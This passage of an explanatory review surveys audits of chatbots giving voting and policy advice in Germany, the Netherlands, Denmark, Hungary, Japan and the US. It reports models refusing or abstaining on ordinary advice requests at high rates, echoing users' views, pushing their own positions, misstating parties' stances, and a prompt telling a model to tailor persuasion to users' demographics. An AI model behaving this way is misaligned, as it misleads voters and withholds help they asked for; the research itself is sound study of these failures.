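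Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of the voters, compared with 19–20% under the formula, the largest increase for any party. So at least nine of the 32 percentage points of mismatch were voters to whom Gemini recommended the AfD and the formula recommended another party. Gemini recommended Die Linke, the party furthest to the left, to 2% of the voters, compared with 5% under the formula. It hardly ever recommended the BSW, a new party that is hard to place on a left-right scale.

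Most mismatches were between two parties on the same side, left or right. Gemini's extra AfD recommendations went overwhelmingly to people whom the formula matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the economically liberal FDP. When the formula matched someone with Die Linke and Gemini recommended another party, it was usually the Social Democrats (SPD). The main exception was a sizeable group whom the formula matched with the SPD but Gemini matched with the CDU/CSU. Someone who only wanted to know whether they leaned left or right would usually have got the same answer from both, but parties on the same side can differ greatly, and for a conservative voter the choice between the CDU/CSU and the AfD may be the main question of the election.

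### Why so many recommendations for the AfD?

One possible explanation, according to Atkinson and Saproza, is that Gemini's training data contained much more text about the AfD than about Die Linke or the BSW, which may have made it more likely to name the AfD. Another is that Gemini places the parties differently from the experts. If it places the CDU/CSU in a more moderate position on immigration than they do, more voters who want restrictions will end up closer to the AfD.

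Gemini may instead follow what political scientists call a directional rule, under which voters want a party that pushes firmly toward their side, even if it goes further than they would. For example, a voter at 8 on immigration is nearer to a party at 8 than to one at 11, but would choose the party at 11 because it will push hardest for the restriction they both want. This would explain why Gemini moved people from the CDU/CSU to the AfD. But the same rule should also have moved people from the SPD to Die Linke, and Gemini did the opposite, so a directional rule is unlikely to fully explain Gemini's recommendations.

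To find the cause of the surplus, it would have helped to ask Gemini to place the seven parties on the three scales and then run the formula on its answers, but Atkinson and Saproza do not report such a test. If the surplus had appeared there too, the cause would be where Gemini places the parties, which a developer could correct by supplying their positions. If not, the cause would be how Gemini combines the issues, which is harder to fix.

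### Was the advice better than the voters' own choices?

The researchers also compared each recommendation with the person's vote. If they had followed Gemini, just over half of the people would have switched to a party closer to them on the three issues, and just over 12% would have switched to one further away. For just over a third, Gemini recommended the party they had voted for. The average gain was 7.84 points of congruence, similar to moving about a point and a half closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance.

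These figures partly result from how Atkinson and Saproza define a gain. They measure it on the three issues given to Gemini, while voters could consider the whole campaign. Someone who shared the FDP's views but was angry about its record in government might have voted for another party, and they would count advice to return to the FDP as an improvement. They acknowledge this and present the comparison with the vote as only a first test.

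The 12% are more informative. The formula picks the party closest to a voter on the three issues, so Gemini could make things worse only for people to whom it recommended a different one. More than a third of these people were closer on those issues to the party they had already chosen than to Gemini's recommendation.

The predicted gain was 43% higher for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% higher for the least educated than for the most educated. The less interested had more to gain because their votes were further from their stated opinions to begin with. Gemini did not advise these groups any better, since its shortfall from the formula did not vary significantly with interest or education. If the result holds in real use, it would be a point in favour of chatbots, because the people who seek out voting advice applications tend to be interested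 in politics already.

### How far the result carries over to real conversations

Using just three issues makes the task easier in one way, because a model needs only a general idea of where each party stands on taxes, immigration and climate. To reproduce a Wahl-O-Mat result, it would need to know each party's answers to 38 specific statements, so the match could well be lower.

Gemini also received the voters in tables of 20 and filled in a column of party names. A model given 20 rows at once could apply the same shortcut to all of them, or let one row affect the next. In a chat, a model advises one person at a time, and that person is more likely to write "I'm worried about rents and I don't trust the Greens" than to send six numbers. Atkinson and Saproza used batches to save time, and their repeat run used them too, so it can't show whether batching affected the recommendations.

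The prompt required exactly one party name per voter and no comment, so Gemini could not abstain or offer a shortlist. Election-time audits have examined how chatbots respond when they can do either. The study also tested only one model, Gemini, and other companies' models may lean toward other parties.

The formula only approximates an actual voting advice application, because experts place the parties instead of the parties answering for themselves. This is probably a smaller problem. Garzia and colleagues summarize a 2026 comparison by Mattia Gatti, which found that data from voting advice applications and traditional surveys broadly agree on how close voters are to parties. Still, a 68% match with this formula doesn't imply a 68% match with the Wahl-O-Mat.

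It is also unclear whether Gemini saw how each person voted. Atkinson and Saproza say that it received only positions and priorities, but in describing their data preparation, they list the party each person voted for among the columns they kept. If Gemini did receive that column, the column seems to have had little influence, since the advice matched the vote for only a little over a third of the voters.

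### Models with politicians' identities

Other research uses the Wahl-O-Mat to measure the models themselves. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) collected 418 statements from the Wahl-O-Mats of eleven elections. They had six commercial models answer each one with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral", and scored the answers against the parties' own, much as the Wahl-O-Mat does for a voter. They then repeated the test with prompts that began with either "I am" or "You are", followed by the name, party, gender, year of birth and education of a leading member of parliament.

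Giving a model a politician's identity shifted its answers toward that politician's party, but the size of the shift varied widely. Given the identity of the leader of the CDU/CSU group in parliament, GPT-4o's agreement with the CDU/CSU rose by more than 24 points, Cohere's Command R+'s by more than 12, and Claude 3 Sonnet's by only a little over 2. Even large shifts would not always have put the politician's party first in the Wahl-O-Mat's results. Given the identity of the AfD's leader in parliament, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet still agreed more with the CDU/CSU and the FDP than with the AfD.

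The two versions of the prompt, a user profile ("I am") and a role persona ("You are"), gave almost the same results. Batzner and colleagues conclude that "sycophancy", a model's tendency to echo its user's views, is a poor description of what they measured. A sycophantic model should react more to "I am" than to "You are". It seems more likely that these models used either sentence as a cue for which answers to give.

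None of this shows which party the models would recommend, because even when the prompt begins with "I am", the model only states an opinion on a policy and doesn't name a party. To recommend one, it would also need to identify the parties' positions and compare them with the voter's. Batzner and colleagues tested the first of these steps separately by asking the models how each party had answered each statement. The models were often wrong, especially about the SPD and the CDU/CSU, Germany's two large centrist parties, though GPT-4o was the most accurate. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more accurate.

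Models' recommendations may even run opposite to their stated opinions. When Dormuth and colleagues gave the 2025 statements to GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models, the answers agreed with Die Linke 76% of the time on average and with the AfD 28% of the time. Gemini, however, recommended the AfD to 29% of German voters and Die Linke to 2%. Because these are different models, the results don't prove that any single model agrees more with Die Linke but recommends the AfD more often. They are still a good reason not to predict a chatbot's voting advice from its own political leaning.

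The scoring rule also affects how closely a model appears to match each party. Under the Wahl-O-Mat's rule, a neutral answer earns half the points whenever the party has taken a side. Claude 2.1 mostly avoided taking a position, so it seemed to agree with every party about equally, from 51% for the AfD to 57% for the Greens. When Batzner and colleagues counted only identical answers, its scores fell to between 4% and 14%. Claude 3 Sonnet also gave many neutral answers, which may be why a politician's identity had little effect on it.

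No published experiment appears to have tested how a model given a role persona advises voters. The closest work, *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), has models play individual members of the parliament and tries to predict how they voted. The models followed their personas more closely when they wrote an open answer before choosing an option. The study tests how well a model imitates a politician, so it leaves open whether a chatbot told "You are a conservative" would recommend a conservative party to a left-wing voter. The shifts in GermanPartiesQA suggest that it might. But Song and colleagues' right-wing and left-wing personas shifted replies to users in nearly the same direction, so the outcome is hard to predict.

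### Chatbots built for voting advice

In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot specifically for elections with GPT-4o, and 331 people in Germany tried it before the 2024 European Parliament election. After some open questions, the user picks at least three parties and several topics. The chatbot then presents ten policy proposals one at a time, asks for "yes", "no" or "maybe", explains how each party compares, and finishes with a ranking.

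The prompt includes the scoring rule. A party gains a point if it and the user take the same side, loses a point if they take opposite sides, and gets nothing if either is neutral. A user who answers "maybe" to everything would therefore leave all the parties tied at zero. The Wahl-O-Mat differs slightly because it counts two neutral answers as full agreement.

This chatbot resembles a voting advice application because it follows a written rule, but its language model generates the proposals during the conversation, takes the parties' positions from its training, and keeps the score in its own text. Two users with identical opinions could therefore get different proposals and different rankings. Zhu and colleagues were studying how people used the chatbot and what they thought of it, so they did not compare its rankings with an application's. Only 39% of the participants responded to all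 ten proposals. The prompt also instructed the model to be convincing by adapting its rhetoric to the user's demographics and preferences, so two users with the same score could get quite different arguments for it.

Chatbots can misstate parties' positions even when they look them up instead of recalling them. Two German chatbots, Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE, base their answers on searches of the parties' election programmes. They mainly inform voters about party positions and leave voters to do the matching. Dormuth and colleagues compared the chatbots' answers with those the parties had given for the Wahl-O-Mat. Wahl.Chat's answers differed in 25% of cases and WAHLWEISE's in more than half. In about 5.5% of cases, Wahl.Chat gave the exact opposite of the party's answer. For example, the FDP had agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels, but Wahl.Chat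 inferred from the party's enthusiasm for climate-friendly technology that it was probably against this.

Errors at this rate could easily change a ranking. With 38 statements, Wahl.Chat would get about two of a party's positions backwards and another seven or so wrong by one step. If all the errors pointed the same way, they would shift the party's Wahl-O-Mat score by around 15 percentage points. Many would cancel out in practice, but fewer than six points separate the first and second parties in bpb's example.

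A safer design leaves the matching to the published formula and uses the chatbot only to explain the statements. Kamoen and colleagues tested applications with built-in chatbots in three experiments, summarized by Garzia and colleagues. Users were less confused than with a standard application and felt they knew more, whatever their level of political knowledge. A poor explanation can still lead someone to give an answer they don't mean, but how the model represents the parties no longer affects which one ranks first.

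## Why do voters with different views get the same few parties, or no party at all?

During several recent election campaigns, researchers asked chatbots which party an invented voter should support. They presented one party's answers to a voting advice application as the voter's own opinions, so they already knew which party fit best. This should be easier than advising a real person, who rarely agrees with any party on everything.

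The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) ran such a test before the election of 29 October 2025. It gave 200 typical profiles for each party in parliament to the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, according to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*. The authority built the profiles from the statements in two established voting advice applications and asked the chatbots for the three best parties for each profile, according to its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026).

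*AP warns* (2025), the authority's press release, reported that either the PVV (Geert Wilders's far-right party) or GroenLinks-PvdA (an alliance of greens and Labour) came first in over 56% of cases. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%, so the other three averaged roughly 48% if all four received the same profiles. If each of the 15 parties in parliament had the same number of profiles, accurate advice would have put one of these two first in about 13% of cases.

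The chatbots hardly ever ranked the farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democratic CDA, the Calvinist SGP or DENK first, even for profiles that matched those parties' positions exactly. They sent most left-wing progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-wing conservative ones to the PVV, and almost never recommended parties in the centre. The authority calls this a "stofzuigereffect", or vacuum cleaner effect. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA.

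These figures count only the party ranked first. A chatbot that listed three parties and put the CDA second would still have given a CDA voter something useful, but a CDA voter who asked for only one party would not see the CDA.

### Different advice for left and right, the same advice within each side

The Dutch chatbots responded to the profiles, since left-wing and right-wing voters got different parties. But they seem to have used the profiles mainly to classify voters as left-wing or right-wing, and then named that side's usual party.

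Suppose six parties have 100 voters each, three on the left and three on the right. A chatbot recommends the Red Party to every voter on the left and the Blue Party to every voter on the right. Every voter gets a party on their own side, but 400 of the 600 get a party other than their own.

| How a researcher checks the advice | Result |
|---|---|
| Does it name a party on the voter's side? | 600 of 600 voters |
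| Does it name the voter's own best party? | 200 of 600 voters |
| Do a left-wing and a right-wing voter get different parties? | Always |
| Do voters of two different left-wing parties get different parties? | Never |

This chatbot gives left-wing and right-wing voters different advice, but the profile has no effect for someone choosing between two left-wing parties. Of the 15 possible pairs of parties, nine combine a left-wing party with a right-wing one. The chatbot would give different advice to the two parties' voters in those nine pairs (60%) and identical advice in the other six. A researcher who compared only "I am left-wing" with "I am right-wing" would conclude that the profile fully controls the advice.

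Gemini's excess AfD recommendations in Germany are a weaker case of the same thing. Atkinson and Saproza found that they went mostly to voters who were closer to other right-of-centre parties.

### Recommendations and the models' own leanings in Denmark

If the models' advice simply reflected their own political leanings, their stated opinions and their advice should favor the same parties. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues at CAISA, Denmark's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society, tested both, using data collected in February and March 2026 from several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The University of Copenhagen's news release on the study, *Researchers*, describes two experiments.

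Researchers gave the models questions from Danish candidate tests, which are voting advice applications that match voters with individual candidates. The models' answers put them in the centre or left of it, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. The researchers then built fictitious voters out of real candidates' answers and asked the models to recommend parties to these voters. The models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

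Neither of the parties closest to the models' own answers is among the three favourites, which counts against the idea that the models were steering voters toward their own politics. The favourites come from the left, the centre and the right, while the three missing parties are all right of centre, as one would expect if the models had sent those parties' voters to Liberal Alliance. The university's summary contains no rates for individual parties, so we can't compare the size of the Danish pattern with that of the Dutch one.

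### Ten identical questions in Hungary

The Dutch and Danish results could still come from models that have accurate information about each party's positions but favour a few parties in their advice. In Hungary, the chatbots often seemed to lack accurate information about the options. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a campaign group that wants stricter oversight of chatbots, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini on 23 and 24 March 2026, shortly before the parliamentary election. It built five voter profiles from the positions of five parties in a draft questionnaire by Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application. For each profile, the researchers asked each chatbot ten times for voting advice and ten times for a percentage match with every party, for a total of 200 replies.

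The user says they want to vote but aren't sure for whom, lists their views and asks for advice. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary analysis, covers the profiles of Fidesz, then in government, and Tisza, its main challenger. Each row below is based on ten replies to the same message.

| Chatbot and profile | Named the profile's party as the best fit | Mentioned Tisza at all | Included parties not standing |
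|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ChatGPT, Tisza profile | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini, Fidesz profile | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemini, Tisza profile | 1 | 7 | 10 |

ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition (DK) as the closest match in half of its replies to the Tisza profile. DK was a small party with little chance of passing the 5% threshold for seats, and Tisza later won the election with a two-thirds majority.

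Ten replies per chatbot is a small sample. A chatbot that correctly named Tisza a quarter of the time would still miss it in all ten replies about once in 18 such tests. But the two chatbots together correctly named Tisza in 1 of 20 replies and Fidesz in 15 of 20, and chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that wide. Simon reports in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that the later full study covered all five parties and that both chatbots often failed to pick the right one.

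The percentages were less stable than their precision suggested. For the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT once gave the Socialists (MSZP) a match of 25–35% and another time 60–70%. It never gave Tisza a percentage. It matched the Tisza profile most closely with either DK or Momentum, which was not standing, so some users would have been given a party they couldn't vote for. Gemini sometimes showed almost all the opposition parties at the same distance from the Fidesz profile, despite large differences between those parties.

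Outdated training data is a likely cause. Tisza became a major party only in 2024, so a model trained mostly on older text would have much more information about Fidesz, DK and Momentum than about Tisza. This would also explain why some replies included parties that were no longer standing. Gemini, at least, had some information about Tisza, because it gave the party a percentage in 90% of its replies when asked for matches, but it probably lacked a clear account of the party's positions.

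### Why one party can absorb a whole side

Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, suggested to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the Dutch result arose because a well-known party on the voter's side "seems like a safe choice" to a statistical system. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were forecast to win the most seats.

A model could name the biggest party because it predicts how people with the user's views vote, when the user asked which party best matches those views. Suppose that out of 1,000 voters, 300 support a large right-wing party and 30 support a small one. If 5% of the large party's supporters and 20% of the small party's hold a particular set of opinions, that makes 15 people and 6 people. Someone with these opinions is therefore more likely to vote for the large party, even though the opinions are four times as common among the small party's supporters. A model predicting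 that person's vote would name the large party, even though comparing positions may favor the small one. No published audit seems to have separated prediction from matching, though an audit could easily do so by asking for a prediction in one conversation and a match in another.

Party size can't be the whole explanation. The Dutch chatbots also surprisingly often recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party with less press coverage. In Japan, the models recommended a tiny party to left-wing voters.

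Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, ran the largest of these election-time experiments, with 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 lower house election. The profiles varied by gender, region and type of area, and each included either a left-leaning or right-leaning position on one of 12 issues or no position. Five model versions from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search, recommended a party for the ballot in which people vote for parties instead of candidates.

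Policy positions changed the probability that a model named a given party by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details changed it by 0.5 to 7. Support for amending the constitution raised the share of recommendations for the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) by 50 to 68 points. Opposition raised the share for the Japanese Communist Party by 37 to 98 points. But two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, opposed the amendment just as firmly and got few of these recommendations. The pattern recurred in March 2026 with four of the strongest models then available, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall's article on the study in the freesystems newsletter, puts the Communist Party's share of lower house seats at roughly 0.9%.

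The models did not generally favor the Communists. When a profile contained no policy position, they named the party in at most 7.3% of replies, and three of the five models named the LDP in 41% to 50%.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the convergence to what the models can read. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are free and open, while major Japanese news organizations block the programs that collect text for AI companies. The party's site was among the sources the models cited most. When the researchers asked models to sort web addresses into news media and public relations, the models often classed the party's pages as news.

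This explanation is plausible, but Miyazaki and Hall's own figures are some evidence against it. The two versions of Grok relied mainly on national newspapers, the leading source in 48% and 41% of their replies, while party websites were the leading source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's. If reading the Communist Party's pages caused the convergence, GPT-5 Mini should have moved furthest toward the party, but Grok had the largest shifts. Miyazaki and Hall caution that the citations describe each model's sources and don't explain the differences between models. A firmer test would repeat the experiment with only the Communist Party's pages removed from the search results.

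The format of the advice probably also contributes. A voter who states one opinion fits several parties equally well, and a voting advice application would show them as tied. A chatbot that has to name one party must break the tie. If a model rates the Communists very slightly above Reiwa and the Social Democrats, perhaps because its training data contains more about them, and it always names the best fit, it will recommend the Communists every time. Adding more opinions to the profile could give the model a better basis for choosing, although the Dutch profiles contained plenty of opinions and the same two parties still dominated.

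### When models decline to recommend

Many users get no party at all. The AI Voting Advice Project's *LLM Voting Advice for Politically Aligned Users* measured how often this happens in a simple case, where a user who has already revealed a leaning is choosing between Democrats and Republicans. Twelve models each received six user profiles. The question named either the Democrats or the Republicans first, and the researcher repeated every combination ten times, for 1,440 replies in total.

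The models recommended a Democrat 361 times and a Republican 339 times, and abstained the other 740 times (51.4% of the time). Every recommendation was for the party the user leaned toward. How often the models abstained depended heavily on how the user described that leaning.

| User's description | Abstentions, Democratic version | Abstentions, Republican version |
|---|---|---|
| "Socially and economically" liberal or conservative | 5.8% | 11.2% |
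| Typically, but not always, agrees with the party | 56.2% | 63.7% |
| Agrees with the party on the issues but dislikes its methods | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The researcher considered abstention the appropriate reply to users who disliked their party's methods, and these users account for 411 of the 740 abstentions. For the other four profiles, where the researcher expected a recommendation, the models abstained in 329 of 960 replies (34%). That is well below the headline figure, but still high for users who had more or less answered their own question.

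The perfect accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because with two parties a model only has to tell left from right, which the Dutch chatbots could also do. Four of the six descriptions also contained the party's name. Each prompt ran ten times on settings meant to minimize randomness, so the 700 recommendations are closer to several dozen separate decisions. The result does show that models that abstained could usually identify which party fitted. GPT-5.2, for instance, recommended each party exactly 20 times, as it would if it answered only the plainly liberal and plainly conservative users.

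Models can also abstain more often with users on one side than with those on the other. Each model gave 60 replies to users who leaned Democratic and 60 to users who leaned Republican. The figures below, calculated from the project's results, are the shares of those replies that named a party.

| Model | Abstained overall | Named a party, Democratic-leaning users | Named a party, Republican-leaning users |
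|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 33% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.0% | 33% | 37% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56.7% | 55% | 32% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52.5% | 62% | 33% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 29.2% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% | 67% | 83% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.7% | 90% | 97% |

Llama and Mistral helped Democratic-leaning users more often than Republican-leaning ones, and Qwen and Gemini 2.0 Flash did the reverse. Accuracy scores don't show this difference, because every model scored 100%. But each side had only six prompts, so one prompt can change a model's rate by 17 points. Gemini 3 Flash answered Democratic-leaning users ten more times than Republican-leaning ones, a gap that a single prompt could produce if the model answered it every time.

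The instructions probably raised the number of abstentions. They allowed the model only three replies, "Democrat", "Republican" or "I cannot assist you", so declining was as easy as choosing, and the model could not give a qualified recommendation. Gemini 3 Flash abstained in 110 of its 120 replies (91.7%). When Atkinson and Saproza had the same model fill in a table with one party per German voter and no option to decline, it recommended parties to thousands of people. The two studies also differ in country and in how much they told the model about each voter, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. Still, 91.7% should not be read as the model's abstention rate in general.

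Models in the Japanese experiment abstained much less, in 0% to 20.2% of replies. They included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had abstained in two thirds of its replies in the American test. When a profile in the Japanese experiment contained no policy position, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to make a recommendation 66% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini 55% of the time. In both countries, models made recommendations more often as the user's leaning became clearer. This is sensible behaviour for an adviser, but it gives the most help to people with firm, one-sided views and the least to undecided voters.

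### Declining and recommending in the same reply

In an ordinary chat, it can be hard to tell whether a model has abstained. In the Hungarian test, only Gemini with the Fidesz profile gave explicit voting advice. The other replies analysed the parties at length, sometimes after saying that the choice was up to the user, but still pointed toward particular parties. If a reply begins "I can't tell you whom to vote for" and then presents DK as the closest match to the user's views, most readers will take this as a recommendation for DK. Liberties suspects that the disclaimer makes the rest more persuasive because it sounds careful, which is a reasonable guess, but the researchers did not test it on users.

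When Hall asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in an American congressional election, it declined to recommend anyone, but explained what was on the ballot and offered to compare the parties with his values. He considers this an improvement on earlier models but a poor substitute for advice, because the comparison mostly repeated what the candidates claimed about themselves. For example, if a candidate claimed to care about affordability, the model repeated the claim without checking the candidate's record.

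The results therefore depend on how researchers count the replies. The Hungarian chatbots will look cautious if researchers record every opening disclaimer as an abstention, but if they record which party the reply favours, the chatbots will appear to give confident advice that is often wrong.

### What the companies' rules cover

In 2024, OpenAI worked to ensure that ChatGPT did not recommend candidates "even when asked explicitly". Its current election rules, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, don't include this restriction. They commit the company to keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control" and to avoiding manipulation. They also prohibit political advertising on the platform and the use of OpenAI's products for mass campaign messages for or against a candidate. The rules don't clearly cover a user who lists their own priorities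 and asks which candidate fits them, because ChatGPT could decline in order to stay objective or answer because the user is in control.

Anthropic's rules leave a similar gap. In April, the company wrote in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that Claude's replies should help people "reach their own conclusions" and not push them toward a viewpoint. It trains Claude to do this and repeats the instruction in the text that precedes every conversation on Claude.ai. It also scores new models on whether they treat opposing political views with equal depth, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%. But a model could score high whether it recommended a fitting candidate to everyone who asked or to nobody. Claude has sometimes recommended candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter whom Claude advised to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman,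 a city council member, in an open primary.

*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that when Bernard tried Google's products in June 2026, the default search still left out AI-written text on elections, but the Gemini app and the search engine's AI Mode answered election questions. It also notes that Google's election statement doesn't discuss political bias. xAI has no clear election policy, and Bernard cites a San Francisco Standard report that its chatbot, Grok, readily endorses candidates. This fits Grok's low abstention rate in the American test.

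Bernard points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model when they measure its political bias. A company that trains its model to discuss politics freely but never recommend a candidate has to teach it a fairly fine distinction. The Dutch authority found that the safeguards providers had announced against voting advice often didn't work.

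### European law on voting advice

The European Union's AI Act classes systems used to influence how people vote as high-risk, which subjects them to stricter requirements. The Dutch interior minister, Pieter Heerma, confirmed this to parliament in March 2026, in written answers published as Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker* (2026). The requirements were originally due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as this one until the technical standards companies need to comply are available, or until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

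It's less clear that the high-risk category includes general chatbots. Voting advice websites are built for that purpose, while ChatGPT and Gemini are made for almost anything, including voting advice if people ask for it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens argues that any AI system that gives voting advice should have to meet the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and consistency. Liberties agrees about the danger but considers the legal classification unresolved.

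Regardless of that classification, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce foreseeable risks to democratic processes, as Simon explains. Heerma told parliament that the EU's AI Office already supervises providers on such risks. Large online platforms and search engines have comparable duties under the Digital Services Act, but whether a chatbot counts as a search engine is open to dispute.

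Several websites offered AI-generated voting advice for the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, in towns such as Gouda and Leiden. Local media reported that one of them recommended parties that weren't standing. Heerma acknowledged that no Dutch authority had the power to act against such sites. One of the sites, keus.nl, which ran on Claude, went offline only because its creator took it down.

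## On policy and moral questions, does advice follow the user's view or the model's own?

Researchers can check a party recommendation against a voting advice application, but they have nothing similar for questions such as whether governments should cancel student debt or whether an employee should report fraud despite a confidentiality agreement. They can still ask whether the advice follows the user's view, the view the model gives when asked directly, a mixture of the two, or neither.

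In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured the influence of the user's view and the model's own view separately. They tested three commercial models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5) and three open-weight models (Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B) on 220 contested questions: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software engineering, and 20 on how far to trust AI. For each question, they wrote two opposing one-sentence answers, then asked the models the question in four ways, each time in a new conversation.

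| Framing | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which of the two sides the model would pick if it had to |
| Requested argument | The strongest case for one named side |
| Hypothetical | Help in thinking through a question someone has put to the user, who leans toward one side |
| Advice | Help with a decision the user faces, again with a lean toward one side |

The model's own position here is the side it usually picks when the forced choice is repeated six times per question. Pradhan and colleagues don't claim that the model believes what it picks. They had good reason to measure the position on each question instead of relying on a general political leaning. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens when answering smartvote's questionnaire, but moved toward the centre parties when voting on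 real Swiss referendums.

The user's lean is a very small user profile because it includes only their opinion on the question at hand, not their values. That opinion can conflict with something they care about, so a model that follows it isn't necessarily serving the user's values.

### Separating the two influences

Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4. A positive score means that the reply supports the side the model picked in the forced choice, and a negative score means that it supports the other side. Every question therefore gives two scores per framing, one for a user who leans the model's way and one for a user who leans the other way. From these, Pradhan and colleagues calculate two numbers:

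own influence = (score when the user agrees + score when the user disagrees) / 2

user influence = (score when the user agrees − score when the user disagrees) / 2

Suppose a reply scores +3 when the user agrees with the model's pick and −1 when the user disagrees. The model's own influence is (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, and the user's influence is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. Both users get support for their own side, but the one who disagrees with the model gets much less. If both replies scored +4, own influence would be 4 and user influence 0, because everyone would get the same advice. With scores of +4 and −4, own influence would be 0 and user influence 4. A model that never took a side would score 0 on both.

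When asked to argue a named side, all six models did so at nearly full strength. User influence, which here means the influence of the requested side, averaged 3.87, and own influence was close to zero. All six models could therefore argue for a view they had not picked.

The models followed the user's view less when asked for help in thinking than when asked for arguments. Every model did so in the hypothetical framing. In the advice framing, user influence fell by about another half a point on average, while the influence of the models' own views stayed roughly the same. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the models respond to the higher stakes of a real decision. Whatever the reason, a test that asks a model to argue both sides, as Anthropic's test of even-handedness does, is a poor guide to the advice it will give.

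### Three kinds of policy advice

The models differed most clearly on public policy. The table gives the results for the hypothetical framing. The last two columns follow from the first two. The average score when the user agrees with the model is own influence plus user influence, and the average when the user disagrees is own influence minus user influence.

| Model | Own influence | User influence | Replies with no verdict | Average score, user agrees | Average score, user disagrees |
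|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | +3.34 | −2.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | +3.09 | −2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | +2.94 | −2.56 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | +2.93 | +0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | +0.98 | −0.36 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | +0.68 | −0.60 |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly supported whichever side of a policy question the user said they already favoured.

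Grok's replies favoured its own view much more strongly. On student debt and drug pricing, every reply opened with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Pradhan and colleagues say that Grok overrides the user, which fits those two questions better than the policy questions as a whole, where the user's lean affected Grok's replies almost as much as its own position did. Users who disagreed with Grok got replies that, on average, favoured neither side, probably because the replies favoured Grok's position on some questions and the user's on others.

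Sonnet and Muse abstained in nearly nine out of ten replies, much as several models did when asked for voting advice. When forced to choose, however, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Muse therefore left clear picks out of its advice, whereas Sonnet had few to leave out. Muse did not state a view of its own in any of its 282 scored policy replies.

The prompt may account for some of these abstentions. In the hypothetical framing, the user asks for help thinking a view through and doesn't ask what to conclude. Sonnet typically offered to "pressure-test" the view and then set out arguments, which is a fair response to that request. It might reach a verdict more often if the user asked for one.

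### Why is the pull stronger on moral questions?

All six models pushed their own position most on moral dilemmas and least on policy. Grok can't have pushed more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on policy, though Pradhan and colleagues write that every model did. Grok scored 1.52 on policy, and four times that is about 6, but their scale stops at 4. The ratio could hold for the average of the six models, which is about 0.4 on policy. It would mean little for Muse, because four times its policy score of 0.04 is still almost nothing.

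The choice of questions may explain part of the gap. In one moral dilemma, an executive can secretly look at a competitor's confidential information before making an investment. Sonnet advised against it at full strength, whichever way the user leaned. Most people would want that from an adviser, and the law may well require it. One of the questions on social conventions is whether to stand up while a plane is still taxiing with the seatbelt sign on. In such cases, high own influence may only mean that one side has much better reasons. High own influence is more troubling where experienced engineers disagree, such as on whether a small software team should keep its code in one repository or several.

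To separate the two, researchers could ask people to rate how evenly balanced each question is, then compare policy and moral questions with similar ratings. If the gap persisted, that would be stronger evidence that models treat moral advice differently. Pradhan and colleagues note that companies test their models for political bias, but found no comparable test for contested moral advice.

### Do models tell users that they have a view?

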